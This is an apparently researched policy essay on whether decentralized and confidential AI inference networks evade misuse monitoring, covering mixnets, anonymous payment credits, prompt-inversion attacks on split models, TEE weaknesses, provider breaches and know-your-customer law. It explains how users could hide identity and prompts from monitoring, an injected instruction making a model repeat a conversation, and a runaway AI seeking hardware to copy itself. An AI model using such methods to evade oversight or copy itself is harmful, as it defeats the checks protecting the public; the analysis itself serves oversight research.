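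The open Ollama servers could not add much to this. If all 23,000 hosts in the persistent core wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock, they would produce about 100 billion tokens a day, or 0.4 percent of OpenRouter's volume. Market share is a poor measure of the harm they could do, though, because that would be enough tokens for a thousand attack attempts a day at AISI's limit of 100 million per attack. The weakness of the models on these servers matters more than the low volume.

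Scattered machines have one economic advantage, in that their owners have already paid for them. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a desktop computer that draws 200 watts costs about 3 cents an hour, or 8 cents per million tokens at the speed Classmethod measured. The network must also cover a reward for the owner, the coordinator's costs and the work wasted when machines drop out.

Data centers have an advantage because they can process many users' requests together in a batch. To write one token, a processor has to read all the weights involved from memory, which usually takes longer than the calculation. Suppose a 35 GB model sits in memory that delivers 1,000 GB a second. Each reading takes 35 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 29 tokens a second. With 64 users in a batch, one reading serves all of them, and the hardware produces up to about 1,800 tokens a second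 in total for little extra cost. A home computer can also batch requests, but only if it has enough spare memory and enough requests arrive at the same time. Spreading requests over thousands of machines makes it less likely that enough will reach any one machine together.

The mixture-of-experts design widens the gap. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, so a batch needs 56 tokens to give each expert an average of one. Only a host with a lot of traffic can fill batches large enough to make reading the experts' weights worthwhile. Data centers are also improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that their capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

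Ordinary hosting is already very cheap. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Older open models cost far less. AISI estimated that one of its 100-million-token attacks would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices. Since the savings would be so small, people planning an attack would use scattered machines mainly to avoid being observed, even if that meant a weaker model or a slower answer. They would buy their own hardware for the same reason.

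## How a network can hide who is asking

Encryption hides a message's content but not its sender, and the first half of premise 3 requires a network to hide the sender too. An ordinary prompt reaches the model's host along with a network address, an account and, for paying customers, a link to a payment method. In Brave's podcast interview *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Ken Liu, a Stanford doctoral student who helped create the Open Anonymity Project, mentions the time of the request and the device it came from as two more clues. Such metadata often lets a company group one person's prompts.

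To hide who is asking, a network has to conceal more than the user's name and address. Liao (2025), in *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference*, points out that the timing, number and length of requests, and the computation they need, can identify a user even when the text is encrypted. For example, someone who sends a 6,000-token prompt at 3 a.m. every night is easy to recognize.

### The anonymity set

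A user can be anonymous only within a group. The *anonymity set* is everyone who, as far as an observer can tell, might have sent a given request. If 10,000 people use a relay and an observer can't tell them apart, the observer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the sender. A service with only three users offers almost no anonymity, even if its cryptography is perfect.

The set shrinks when an observer can tell that several requests came from the same person. Suppose a tenth of those 10,000 users are online at any moment, each independently of the others. The first request leaves about 1,000 candidates, a second at another time leaves about 100, and after the fourth only the sender and perhaps one other person remain. This is called an *intersection attack*. A network therefore has to stop observers from linking a user's requests to each other, as well as to a name.

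*SharedRequest* (2026) describes a way to deliberately build an anonymity set. An intermediary groups requests that contain the same generic instruction, adds fake ones, and sends the host a shuffled mix. Users encrypt their private details so that only the host, not the intermediary, can read them. The host can read every prompt but shouldn't be able to tell who sent it. The users share the cost of answering the fake requests.

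### Onion routing and mixnets

A single relay, such as Venice in its Anonymous mode, hides the user from the host but can identify both. *Onion routing* splits this information among several relays, usually three. The user's software chooses the relays and wraps the message in one layer of encryption for each. Each relay removes a layer and can identify only where the message came from and where to send it next. The user's address is therefore visible only to the first relay, and the destination only to the last.

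Tor's relays forward messages without deliberate delay, so the network is fast enough for browsing the web or chatting with a model. But a burst of data that enters the network comes out moments later at about the same size. Someone who watches both ends can match the data going in with the data coming out without decrypting anything, and police have used timing analysis of this kind against Tor users.

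A *mixnet* also uses layered encryption, but it makes all packets the same size, holds each one for a random time, and has users' computers constantly send dummy packets. It is meant to resist a *global passive adversary*, an observer who can see all the traffic but does not interfere with it. In Echomix, the mixnet Liao builds on, the delay at each stop averages 0.2 seconds and follows an exponential distribution. With this distribution, a packet that has already waited a full second is no more likely to leave next than one that has just arrived, so when a packet leaves, the observer can't tell which of the waiting packets it was.

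This works only if enough packets are waiting at each machine. An Echomix user's computer sends 2.5 packets a second, and each packet passes through every layer of the mixnet on the way out and again on the way back. With ten machines per layer, each machine would hold about 1,000 packets at a time if the network had 10,000 users, but only two if it had 20. The network's own machines can add more dummy packets, but this doesn't increase the number of users who could have sent a given request.

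### funion, a mixnet for inference

Liao's proposal, called funion, uses a mixnet to separate the user from the machine that runs the model. Storage servers keep encrypted data in numbered boxes, and relays called couriers carry requests to them. Each box has one key for writing and another for reading. A request goes through five steps:

1. The user's computer encrypts the prompt and writes it to a box.
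2. It picks a compute service at random and sends it two keys, one to read that box and one to write to a new box.
3. The compute service fetches the prompt.
4. It runs the model and writes the answer to the new box.
5. The user's computer collects the answer.

Every step is a round trip through the mixnet. No single party can see both the user and the result. The compute service can read the prompt and the answer but doesn't have the user's address. The storage servers have the box numbers but can't read the prompt or the answer. The couriers carry sealed envelopes without access to the box numbers. The gateway, where the user's packets enter the mixnet, has the address but receives only packets of equal size, many of them dummies.

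Long answers take longer to generate, so an observer could still estimate an answer's length from the time the model takes. The user therefore picks a time limit from a public list, and the compute service holds the answer until that limit. If the model hasn't finished by then, the service returns an error and the user has to try again with a longer limit. From the timing, an observer learns only the limit and whether the job overran it.

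Liao expresses the protection as a guessing game. Two users each submit a job, and an observer who sees all the traffic must guess which answer belongs to which user. Tossing a coin would be right half the time, and the observer's *advantage*, ε, is the amount by which the chance of success differs from one half. Liao's proof sketch gives the bound

ε ≤ 4ε_E + δ

where ε_E is the advantage against one Echomix round trip and δ is the advantage in linking two stored records, which Liao puts at 2^-128 or less. The factor of four comes from the four packets that travel to or from the compute service in steps 3 and 4. The proof replaces them with random packets one at a time, and each replacement changes the observer's chances by at most ε_E. If ε_E were 0.001, the observer would be right at most 50.4 percent of the time.

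That guarantee depends on Echomix's security proof, from which Liao takes ε_E. It also covers only one job. Over 200 jobs, the worst-case advantages add up to 200 × 0.004 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 advantage of an observer who is always right. The bound then guarantees nothing, although the real risk might be much lower. The bound is useful for heavy users only if ε_E is far smaller than 0.001.

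The bound also assumes that certain parties don't work together. Liao examines what pairs of them could learn:

| Colluding parties | What they could learn |
|---|---|
| Gateway and mixing machines | Nothing useful |
| Gateway and storage courier | When a user stored or fetched something, and roughly how much |
| Gateway and compute service | That a particular user started a job, and its time limit |
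| Gateway and storage server | After many days, perhaps which user owns a box |
| Storage courier and compute service | Which fetched prompt led to which stored answer, but not whose it was |
| Compute service and storage servers | Which box held the prompt and which the answer, but not whose they were |

Liao considers the last pair the most dangerous because it breaks the formal guarantee, which is about matching prompts to answers. For someone hiding from a government, the pair of gateway and compute service seems more dangerous. If together they can establish that a particular user started a job, they should also be able to link that user to the prompt, because the compute service has read it. Choosing a new compute service at random for each job makes this less likely, but only a few services may offer the model the user wants.

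### What the delay costs

Liao calculated the speed figures from Echomix's published settings and Nvidia's benchmarks for Llama 3.3 70B on four H100 chips, and leaves tests of a deployed system to future work. One round trip includes nine delays averaging 0.2 seconds each, or 1.8 seconds in all, so five round trips add 9 seconds. A 200-token prompt with a 200-token answer would take 13.0 seconds, compared with about 4 without the mixnet. A 2,000-token answer would take 47.6 seconds, most of it spent running the model. The user would also have to wait for the whole answer instead of reading it as the model writes it.

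The dummy packets use about 6.7 GB of data a day for each user, even if that user sends no requests. Real packets take the place of dummies, so this traffic has room for about 50 requests a minute. That is plenty for a person but not for a large business customer, which may send over a hundred requests a second.

The delay affects agents more, because they often need the result of one call before they can make the next. At 9 extra seconds per call, an agent that makes 200 calls in sequence would take 30 minutes longer. If each call were a 200-token exchange, the task would take 43 minutes instead of 13. Long prompts add to the delay because one packet holds at most 7,500 tokens. A 100,000-token prompt needs 14 packets, and at 2.5 packets a second, the 13 extra packets take about 5 seconds to send, which adds another 17 minutes over 200 such calls.

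Few people would accept a half-hour delay from a coding assistant. An attacker probably would, since half an hour adds little to an attack as long as the one AISI simulated. The delay could still hurt attackers indirectly by keeping ordinary users away. If only people with something to hide use the network, the anonymity set is small and everyone in it looks suspicious.

A mixnet also works badly with models split across many home computers. Liao suggests that splitting a model among several compute services could keep any one of them from seeing all of it. But those services would have to exchange data for every token, and even one mixnet round trip per token would make a 1,000-token answer take half an hour. So funion could satisfy premises 2 and 3 together only where each machine holds a whole model, and even then the compute service can read the prompt.

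### Paying without giving a name

A card payment would identify the user, and a separate blockchain payment for every request would be slow and leave a public record. In February 2026, Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin proposed a design that uses prepaid credit instead, in *ZK API Usage Credits*. Crapis leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, and Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs called smart contracts.

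The user's software creates a secret key, k, and deposits an amount, D, in a smart contract, which adds a code derived from k to a public list. Each request uses up a numbered ticket, i, starting from zero. The software attaches a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the host that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the user's code is somewhere on the list, without revealing where, and that the credit covers the ticket:

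(i + 1) × C_max ≤ D + R

C_max is the most that one request may cost, and R is the total refunded so far. With a deposit of $100 and a maximum of 20 cents per request, the user starts with 500 tickets. If each request costs only 5 cents, the host refunds 15 cents each time, and the deposit covers about 2,000 requests.

A dishonest user might spend one ticket twice. To prevent this, every request includes a point (x, y) on the line

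y = k + a × x

where x is calculated from the message and a from the key and the ticket number. A single point reveals nothing about k, because many different lines pass through it. But two messages sent with the same ticket give two points on the same line, and then anyone can work out k. If the points are (2, 13) and (5, 22), for example, the slope is 3 and k must be 7. (Real keys are enormous numbers.) The host notices the reuse because both requests carry the same serial number, called a *nullifier*, and whoever works out k can claim the deposit.

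Crapis and Buterin also propose a second deposit to discourage misuse, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. The host can destroy this deposit if a request breaks its rules, but it can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to invent violations. The blockchain records the penalty without exposing the user. This gives a host some power over customers it can't identify, though a determined attacker may be willing to lose the deposit.

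In October 2026, the Ethereum Foundation and the Open Anonymity Project launched a working version called zkAPI. *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the user submits one proof to get a temporary access key with a spending limit, instead of attaching a proof to every prompt. The user then sends prompts with that key straight to the model's host. When the key expires, the payment server deducts what the user spent. Using one proof should be faster, but the host can link all the prompts sent with the same key.

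The host still sees the text and timing of every prompt and answer. It also sees the user's network address, unless the user connects through Tor or a similar tool. The original deposit is visible on Ethereum's public ledger, so the anonymity set can't be larger than the number of people who have paid in. An exchange that sold them the cryptocurrency may know their names. Pooling deposits this way resembles a cryptocurrency mixer, which could matter legally.

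The host may also be able to link requests that arrive with different keys. A former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, replying to Crapis and Buterin on their forum, noted that a host can record the length of each answer, the delay before its first token and other traces of how the model ran. With enough requests, the host could sort these records into groups that each probably come from one user. He compared this to traffic analysis of Tor, where a system called DeepCorr matched the two ends of connections with about 96 percent accuracy. He proposed selling answers in a few fixed sizes, such as 256 or 512 tokens, and estimated that this would raise costs by 20 to 40 percent.

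He also found a mistake in an alternative version of the design. In that version, the host received the same encrypted balance it had signed after the previous request, so it could link each user's requests. The specification now changes the encrypted balance's appearance each time.

Someone who combines zkAPI with Tor can already hide their name and IP address from a model's host fairly well. Hiding from an observer who can watch both ends of the connection is harder and would take something like funion, which exists mainly as a design.

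### What people write and do

The host can still learn a lot from the prompt itself. In the Brave interview, Liu gives the example of a user who uploads a CV and then starts an hour-long therapy session. Removing the metadata hardly helps this user, since few people could have written both. Removing metadata works better for a question such as where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, because many people might ask it and it is sensitive only when a name is attached.

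Even prompts without personal details can identify their author. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) collected more than 175,000 real conversations from over 25,000 users. They treated the latest quarter of these conversations as anonymous and looked for the most similar earlier ones, using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In a set of programmers' conversations with coding agents, they correctly matched at least one conversation to its author for 50 to 75 percent of about 30 known users. Among 500 to 1,500 known users of a general chatbot, the figure was at most about 10 percent.

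In both cases, they allowed the method to wrongly match up to 10 percent of the users who weren't in the host's records. If an anonymous service had 1,000 users known to the host and 10,000 unknown ones, the chatbot result would mean about 100 correct identifications and 1,000 false ones. An investigator could use such a match as a lead but not as proof.

Pham and colleagues tested several defenses that rewrite the prompts, including Open Anonymity's own tool for removing names and quirks of style, and found that they made a negligible difference. Users are better protected if they have never used the same host under their own names, because the method needs earlier conversations for comparison.

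People who publish a lot have less protection, because anonymous text can be compared with their public writing. *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (jefftk, 2026) reports the journalist Kelsey Piper's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 could recognize her writing from short snippets. In 2023, jefftk had needed custom code to identify people on one internet forum, but by 2026 asking a chatbot to guess the author was enough.

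An anonymous connection to a model also doesn't hide what the user does with the answer. An agent that breaks into a company's network has to connect to it from somewhere, and the company may have logged that connection. An extortionist has to collect the money, and someone following instructions for a weapon has to buy the materials. Attackers can disguise these steps too, but each needs its own precautions, and one mistake may expose them. Investigators can follow such traces without seeing a prompt, though often only after the attack has begun.

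## How a network can hide what is asked

A prompt can reveal who wrote it even when the connection doesn't, so the second half of premise 3, that the network must also hide the text, matters as much as the first. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt only on its way to the machine that runs the model. That machine normally decrypts the prompt in order to process it, which lets the machine's owner read it too.

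### Splitting the model does not hide the prompt

Splitting a model between strangers doesn't guarantee that the user's question stays hidden. A machine in the middle of a Petals chain holds only a few of the layers and receives lists of numbers instead of words, but its owner may still be able to work out what the user asked. The developers of Petals warned against relying on the split for privacy, and later studies have measured how much the numbers reveal.

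Each layer adjusts a token's vector, or list of numbers, based on the tokens before it, but the token itself still influences the vector much more than its neighbors do. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) compared the sentence "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer, the vectors differed greatly at the changed word and far less at the words after it. Vectors for the same token therefore form clusters. A machine owner can locate these clusters by sending known text through the network as an ordinary customer and recording the vectors that reach their machine.

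Open weights make the attack even easier, because an attacker with the whole model can test guesses. A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can work out the prompt one token at a time. With 50,000 possible tokens, a 1,000-token prompt takes at most 50 million guesses, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once would be infeasible. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, used this idea to recover prompts almost perfectly from several open models, even when the vectors had been shuffled or had noise added to them.

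The prompt should be hardest to recover at the last machine in a chain, because the vectors that reach it have already passed through most of the model's layers. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this position in a chain of four machines. Its method recovered 88.4 percent of the tokens, compared with 22.8 percent for the best earlier method. At that rate, most prompts are easy to understand.

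| What the attacker has | Model | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited test prompts (Luo and colleagues) | Llama 3.2, Phi-3.5 and two older models | Over 90% in most settings |
| Few test prompts and no sample texts (Luo and colleagues) | The same four | Usually over 50% |
| The whole model (Qu and colleagues) | Llama-65B | 88.4% |
| The original model, but not the user's private changes to it (Qu and colleagues) | Guanaco-65B, a modified Llama | 85.4% |

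Image prompts can leak too. In *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Chang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed detailed images from the early layers of four model families, and the general content of the images from any layer.

In all these attacks, the machine does its share of the work correctly, so the user cannot detect them. An investigator who contributed a machine to such a network could use the same attacks to read the prompts passing through it.

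### Scrambling the numbers

Qu and colleagues recovered 79.5 percent of the tokens even after adding random noise to the vectors, which is the obvious defense. They also found that the usual defenses either spoil the model's answers or make it too slow to be practical. *Hidden No More* proposes dividing the prompt by position instead, so that no machine receives the vectors for the whole text. This is fast, but it protects the user only if the machines' owners don't combine the vectors they receive.

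A more promising method scrambles the model along with the prompt. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user picks a secret reordering of the model's vocabulary and transforms all the weights to match. The host runs the transformed model on scrambled tokens and returns a scrambled answer, which the user's computer translates back. A 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-V3.1 transformed this way lost at most 3.5 percent in accuracy and ran about as fast as usual. Known attacks recovered fewer than 5 percent of the tokens.

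That is a far better result than earlier scrambling methods achieved, but the evidence is mostly that today's attacks fail. A better attack might succeed, as has happened with earlier defenses. The method also suits a bank or hospital better than a person with a laptop, because the user has to prepare and upload a private copy of the model. At 8 bits per parameter, that copy is 671 GB and would take about 15 hours to send at 100 Mbit/s. Hosting would also cost much more, because users with different secrets need different weights and the host couldn't batch their requests together.

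### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result without decrypting anything. *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) defines *multi-party computation* as a way for several parties who distrust one another to compute a joint result while each keeps its data private.

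One common form of multi-party computation splits every number into shares. Suppose the secret number is 7. The user sends 12 to one machine and −5 to another. Each machine multiplies its share by a weight of 3, giving 36 and −15, and the results add up to 21, which is 3 × 7. Real systems draw the shares at random from an enormous range, so one share alone reveals nothing. The method works well for multiplying by known weights. But a language model also multiplies hidden numbers by each other and applies functions that aren't simple sums, and for those steps the machines have to exchange messages repeatedly.

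These techniques make inference extremely slow. BumbleBee, a system that combines both, needs about 8 minutes to generate a single token from LLaMA-7B, according to Lin and colleagues. A 1,000-token answer would take five and a half days. A gaming card can easily run an unprotected model of that size at 30 tokens a second, over 14,000 times faster. LLaMA-7B is also small by current standards. Kimi K3 uses about 15 times as many parameters for each token, so one token would take about two hours if the time grew in proportion.

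### What an attestation proves

A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids this slowdown by working on ordinary, decrypted data in a protected area of the machine. The difficulty is convincing a distant user that such an area exists and contains the right software. Attestation does this in five steps:

1. As the machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads into the protected area. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
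2. That software creates two keys, a public one for encrypting messages and a private one for decrypting them. The private key never leaves the protected area.
3. The user's program sends a random number. The processor replies with a certificate that contains the number, the fingerprint and the public key, and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old certificate.
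4. The user's program checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one for the published source code, and makes sure that the machine isn't in a debugging mode that would let its owner look inside.
5. The program encrypts the prompt with the public key. The software in the TEE decrypts it, runs the model, and encrypts the answer with a key from the user.

The graphics chip needs its own protection and its own certificate, since most of the calculation happens there. On chips that support this, the slowdown is modest. Lin and colleagues report that PipeLLM, a system for running models on protected graphics chips, loses less than 20 percent of throughput on models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. Many older data-center chips lack this feature, as do Nvidia's gaming cards.

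The user has to trust the developers of the software in the TEE as well as the chip maker, because a fingerprint identifies code without showing that the code is safe. (The same software could include a misuse filter.) Somebody also has to do the checking in step 4. Miller describes how outside auditors can do some of it afterwards, using public logs of certificates and code changes, but a user who relies on them learns of a problem only after sending the prompt.

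### When the protected machine is in a stranger's home

The reliability of attestation also depends on who has physical access to the machine. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published several attacks, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment to defeat the protections of Intel or AMD processors. Some exposed the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with a stolen key can produce a valid attestation for a machine that protects nothing. Several blockchain projects, including Phala, issued emergency updates within hours of the first disclosures.

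Intel and AMD don't design these products to withstand such attacks. That is reasonable in a guarded data center, where the cloud company controls who enters and would lose its customers if its staff tampered with the machines. In a decentralized network, the node operator has physical access, and this is the person the TEE is supposed to keep out. The operator works unsupervised and may have joined under a false name. A police force could also buy a suitable server, extract its keys and offer it to the network as an ordinary machine.

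Some developers have responded by trying to prove where a machine is located. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, describes Proof of Cloud, which uses witnesses to show that a TEE belongs to a known cloud operator. Witnesses are needed because the clouds' own certificates don't prove this. Google Cloud's attestation, for example, included no real endorsement by Google for the main Intel and AMD TEEs.

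Proof of Cloud makes confidentiality more credible but the network less decentralized. If users accept only machines in recognized data centers, the network runs on hardware belonging to companies that a government can find. The government still couldn't read the prompts, but it could order those companies to disconnect the machines.

### Leaks around the hardware

The best evidence of what happens to prompts in practice comes from a test that HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, ran with his team from July to November 2026. They planted fake secrets in two million prompts to AI services (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). A typical secret was a login key for an empty cloud account. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, so anyone who tried to use it revealed where it had leaked (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*).

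*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that at least three providers had suffered breaches without noticing. At one, thieves took every request that Moore's team sent during a few short periods, and tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for *zero data retention*, a setting under which the provider promises not to store prompts routinely.

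The test also covered a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller. Any reseller there could log the prompts it received. The ones the team traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, trying the stolen logins one at a time. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of how strangers behave when they can read a network's prompts, though it doesn't show how many resellers stole logins.

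OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each being one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter didn't name the three providers, but Miller believes they included Phala, whose customers had paid for protection against this kind of theft.

**Phala.** In Miller's account, the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. The breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attackers also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), a flaw in the company's cloud interface had let an attacker add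 a script to some customers' protected machines in June, and the script may have read decrypted settings.

NEAR AI had its TEE switched on, but an intruder got in through the software running inside it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces the breach to a flaw in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The intruder could run code on one server and, on November 8, could have watched requests while the server processed them, including confidential ones. Miller adds that NEAR AI had never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, and that a second bug, in the company's own proxy, let an outsider reach them. Teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had noticed the missing password in August but overlooked the two flaws that made it dangerous.

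The researcher KTibow found a weakness in how Venice's end-to-end encrypted mode returned answers. The TEE encrypts each answer with the user's key, but that key traveled in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrote every time. An insider or intruder at Venice could therefore have substituted another key and read the answer. KTibow also argued that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the whole conversation, which would expose the prompt too. Miller does not report that anyone exploited the flaw. Four volunteer reviews had missed it since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar.

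None of this required an attack on the chips. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a shared component called dstack, and of no program that pays outsiders to report flaws in them. More money and attention help, but even a large company starts with many mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the TEE system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp and found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

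### Checking that a machine ran the right model

Machine owners can save money by running a smaller model than promised, and they could also run a sabotaged one. A few test questions won't reliably reveal the swap, since a slightly weaker model answers most of them just as well. Attestation can show which model is running if the certificate covers the weights, but Bednar found in an audit that Venice's did not.

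TOPLOC, a method from the decentralized AI company Prime Intellect, works without special hardware. For every 32 tokens it writes, the host saves a 258-byte record of the largest intermediate values in the model, which adds up to about 8 KB for a 1,000-token answer. A checker later runs the prompt and the answer through the model the host promised to use and compares the values. The comparison allows for small differences, because different graphics chips round numbers differently. Checking is much faster than writing the answer, because the model can process all the known tokens together. In Prime Intellect's tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

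The network can catch cheating by checking only a random sample of answers. If it checks 5 percent, an owner who cheats on 100 answers has a 99.4 percent chance of being caught. That deters cheating only if the owner has something to lose, such as a deposit or a good reputation. Somebody must also run the checks and impose the penalty. *Parallax* (2025) mentions SAKSHI, a framework that gives part of this job to a blockchain and rewards volunteers through a "proof-of-inference" layer.

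Checks of this kind conflict with confidentiality because the checker needs the text. Users could do the checking themselves, but a user whose hardware can run the whole model has little need for the network. If a third party did it, another stranger would read the prompt. The network could run the checker in a TEE, but then all the conditions on hardware and location would apply again. An owner who passes every check may still have copied the prompt, since TOPLOC tests only whether the calculation was right.

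### What confidentiality costs now

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the only practical way today to hide prompts when running a large model on someone else's machine. It slows the model only slightly, but it requires recent server hardware, preferably in a guarded building, which excludes most of the home computers that make decentralized networks hard to control. Running a smaller model at home removes the need for a TEE, but the cheapest complete machine on Moore's list, Nvidia's DGX Spark, costs $6,950, well above the price Bednar assumed.

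Past leaks show a risk to users, but regulators can't base misuse monitoring on them. A bug may expose some prompts to a thief or a lucky investigator for a few days, but providers fix such bugs once they find them. In normal operation, a working TEE prevents the host from reading prompts, which is enough to defeat routine screening outside the protected area. The second half of premise 3 is therefore true of well-run servers with protected chips but false of models split between ordinary home computers. Even for the protected servers, it is not reliably true against a government that can get physical access to them.

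Confidential services are also starting to sell models without built-in refusals. NEAR AI launched such models for cybersecurity work in October 2026 and opened them to every account.

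## Know-your-customer rules when the customer is hidden

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are attractive for confidential services because a company may know who its customers are even if it cannot read their prompts. Premise 4 is that these rules fail when nobody in the network knows who the user is. How true this is depends on who has to check identities. The original proposal gave that job to large cloud companies, whose biggest customers are hard to hide.

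### A scheme for a few large customers

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud firms had no duty to verify customers before renting out advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that couldn't legally import the chips could use them over the internet instead. Under their proposed scheme, the provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and take notice at, say, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. It would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks. The threshold might start at the compute used to train GPT-4, a run that cost an estimated $50 million.

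Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases. Training a frontier model takes thousands of connected chips, and a customer usually has to negotiate with a sales team to get that many. Almost all other customers use a tiny fraction of that number.

Egan and Heim deliberately kept the number of customers in their scheme small. They knew that some small models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but they left those to other safeguards. A scheme for the largest AI projects would burden only companies that could afford it. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Banks also needed pressure to comply. US regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks obeyed them. A $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston then led banks to file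 far more reports, but it also led to more evasion by customers.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim wrote with other co-authors, broadens the compute provider's job to four roles. As *securers*, providers protect models and infrastructure from theft. As *record keepers*, they log who used how much compute. As *verifiers*, they check what customers claim about themselves and their work, and as *enforcers*, they refuse or withdraw service.

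Little of this carries over to an anonymous network. Protecting a model from theft is pointless once its weights are public. A coordinator can keep records, and any machine owner can turn away a request, but an anonymous customer can come back with a new wallet. Egan and Heim suggest that KYC could also confirm that whoever rents compute is a legal entity and not a runaway AI system looking for hardware to copy itself onto, but a network that requires only payment from a wallet couldn't make that check.

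### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States came closest to a general duty in January 2024, when the Commerce Department (2024) proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to include proxy services and content delivery networks, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, so an American company running a proxy for an AI network might have had to check its foreign users. A provider that knew of a foreign customer training a large model with potential for cyberattacks would also have had to report the customer's name, payment details and IP addresses, according to Lu (2025) in *Compute Monitoring*.

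The Department of Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA's policy database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as a proposal. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology, still called for a rule of this kind.

The proposal was based on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which called for reports on AI training. The 2021 order, which called for identity checks, seems to still be in force. A Federal Register notice lists it among the measures under a national emergency that the president extended for another year in spring 2026. The department could therefore probably still finish the identity-check rules without a new law.

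Export rules also include some KYC requirements, but these apply to companies that make or buy chips. A January 2025 rule on chip manufacturing came with a KYC vetting form, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licenses for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Officials now review each application and can ask about the buyer, but not about the people who will later send prompts to the buyer's machines.

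The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use chips over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, eeNews Europe reports. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced the U.S. Senate's version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the month before. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). If it isn't law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

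The bill might not cover inference networks anyway. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticizes the Senate text for covering only rented infrastructure, which would let a customer train a model on a managed platform instead. Selling answers from a finished model is even less like renting out a machine. Akash, where customers rent machines to run their own software, fits the text better. The bill would also only authorize restrictions, which a cloud firm can't apply without knowing who its customers are.

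### Who could check whom

If Congress extended know-your-customer rules to inference, someone other than the user would have to ask for the user's documents, and nobody does that when a model runs on a home computer.

The owner of a machine on a decentralized network can't easily find out who its customers are. A volunteer in Petals sees only a network address, and an owner whose users connect through Tor or a mixnet doesn't see even that. Identity checks would also cost far more than the machine earns. The desktop computer that Classmethod tested generated 108 tokens a second, or about 9.3 million a day if it ran constantly. At an assumed price of 20 cents per million tokens, it would earn $1.87 a day. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens and one in ten goes to a new customer, the owner gets about 930 new customers a day. Checking their identities would cost $930 at $1 each, and even at one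 cent each it would cost five times what the machine earns. The owner would also have to store strangers' passport details securely at home. Faced with these requirements, most hobbyists would switch their machines off.

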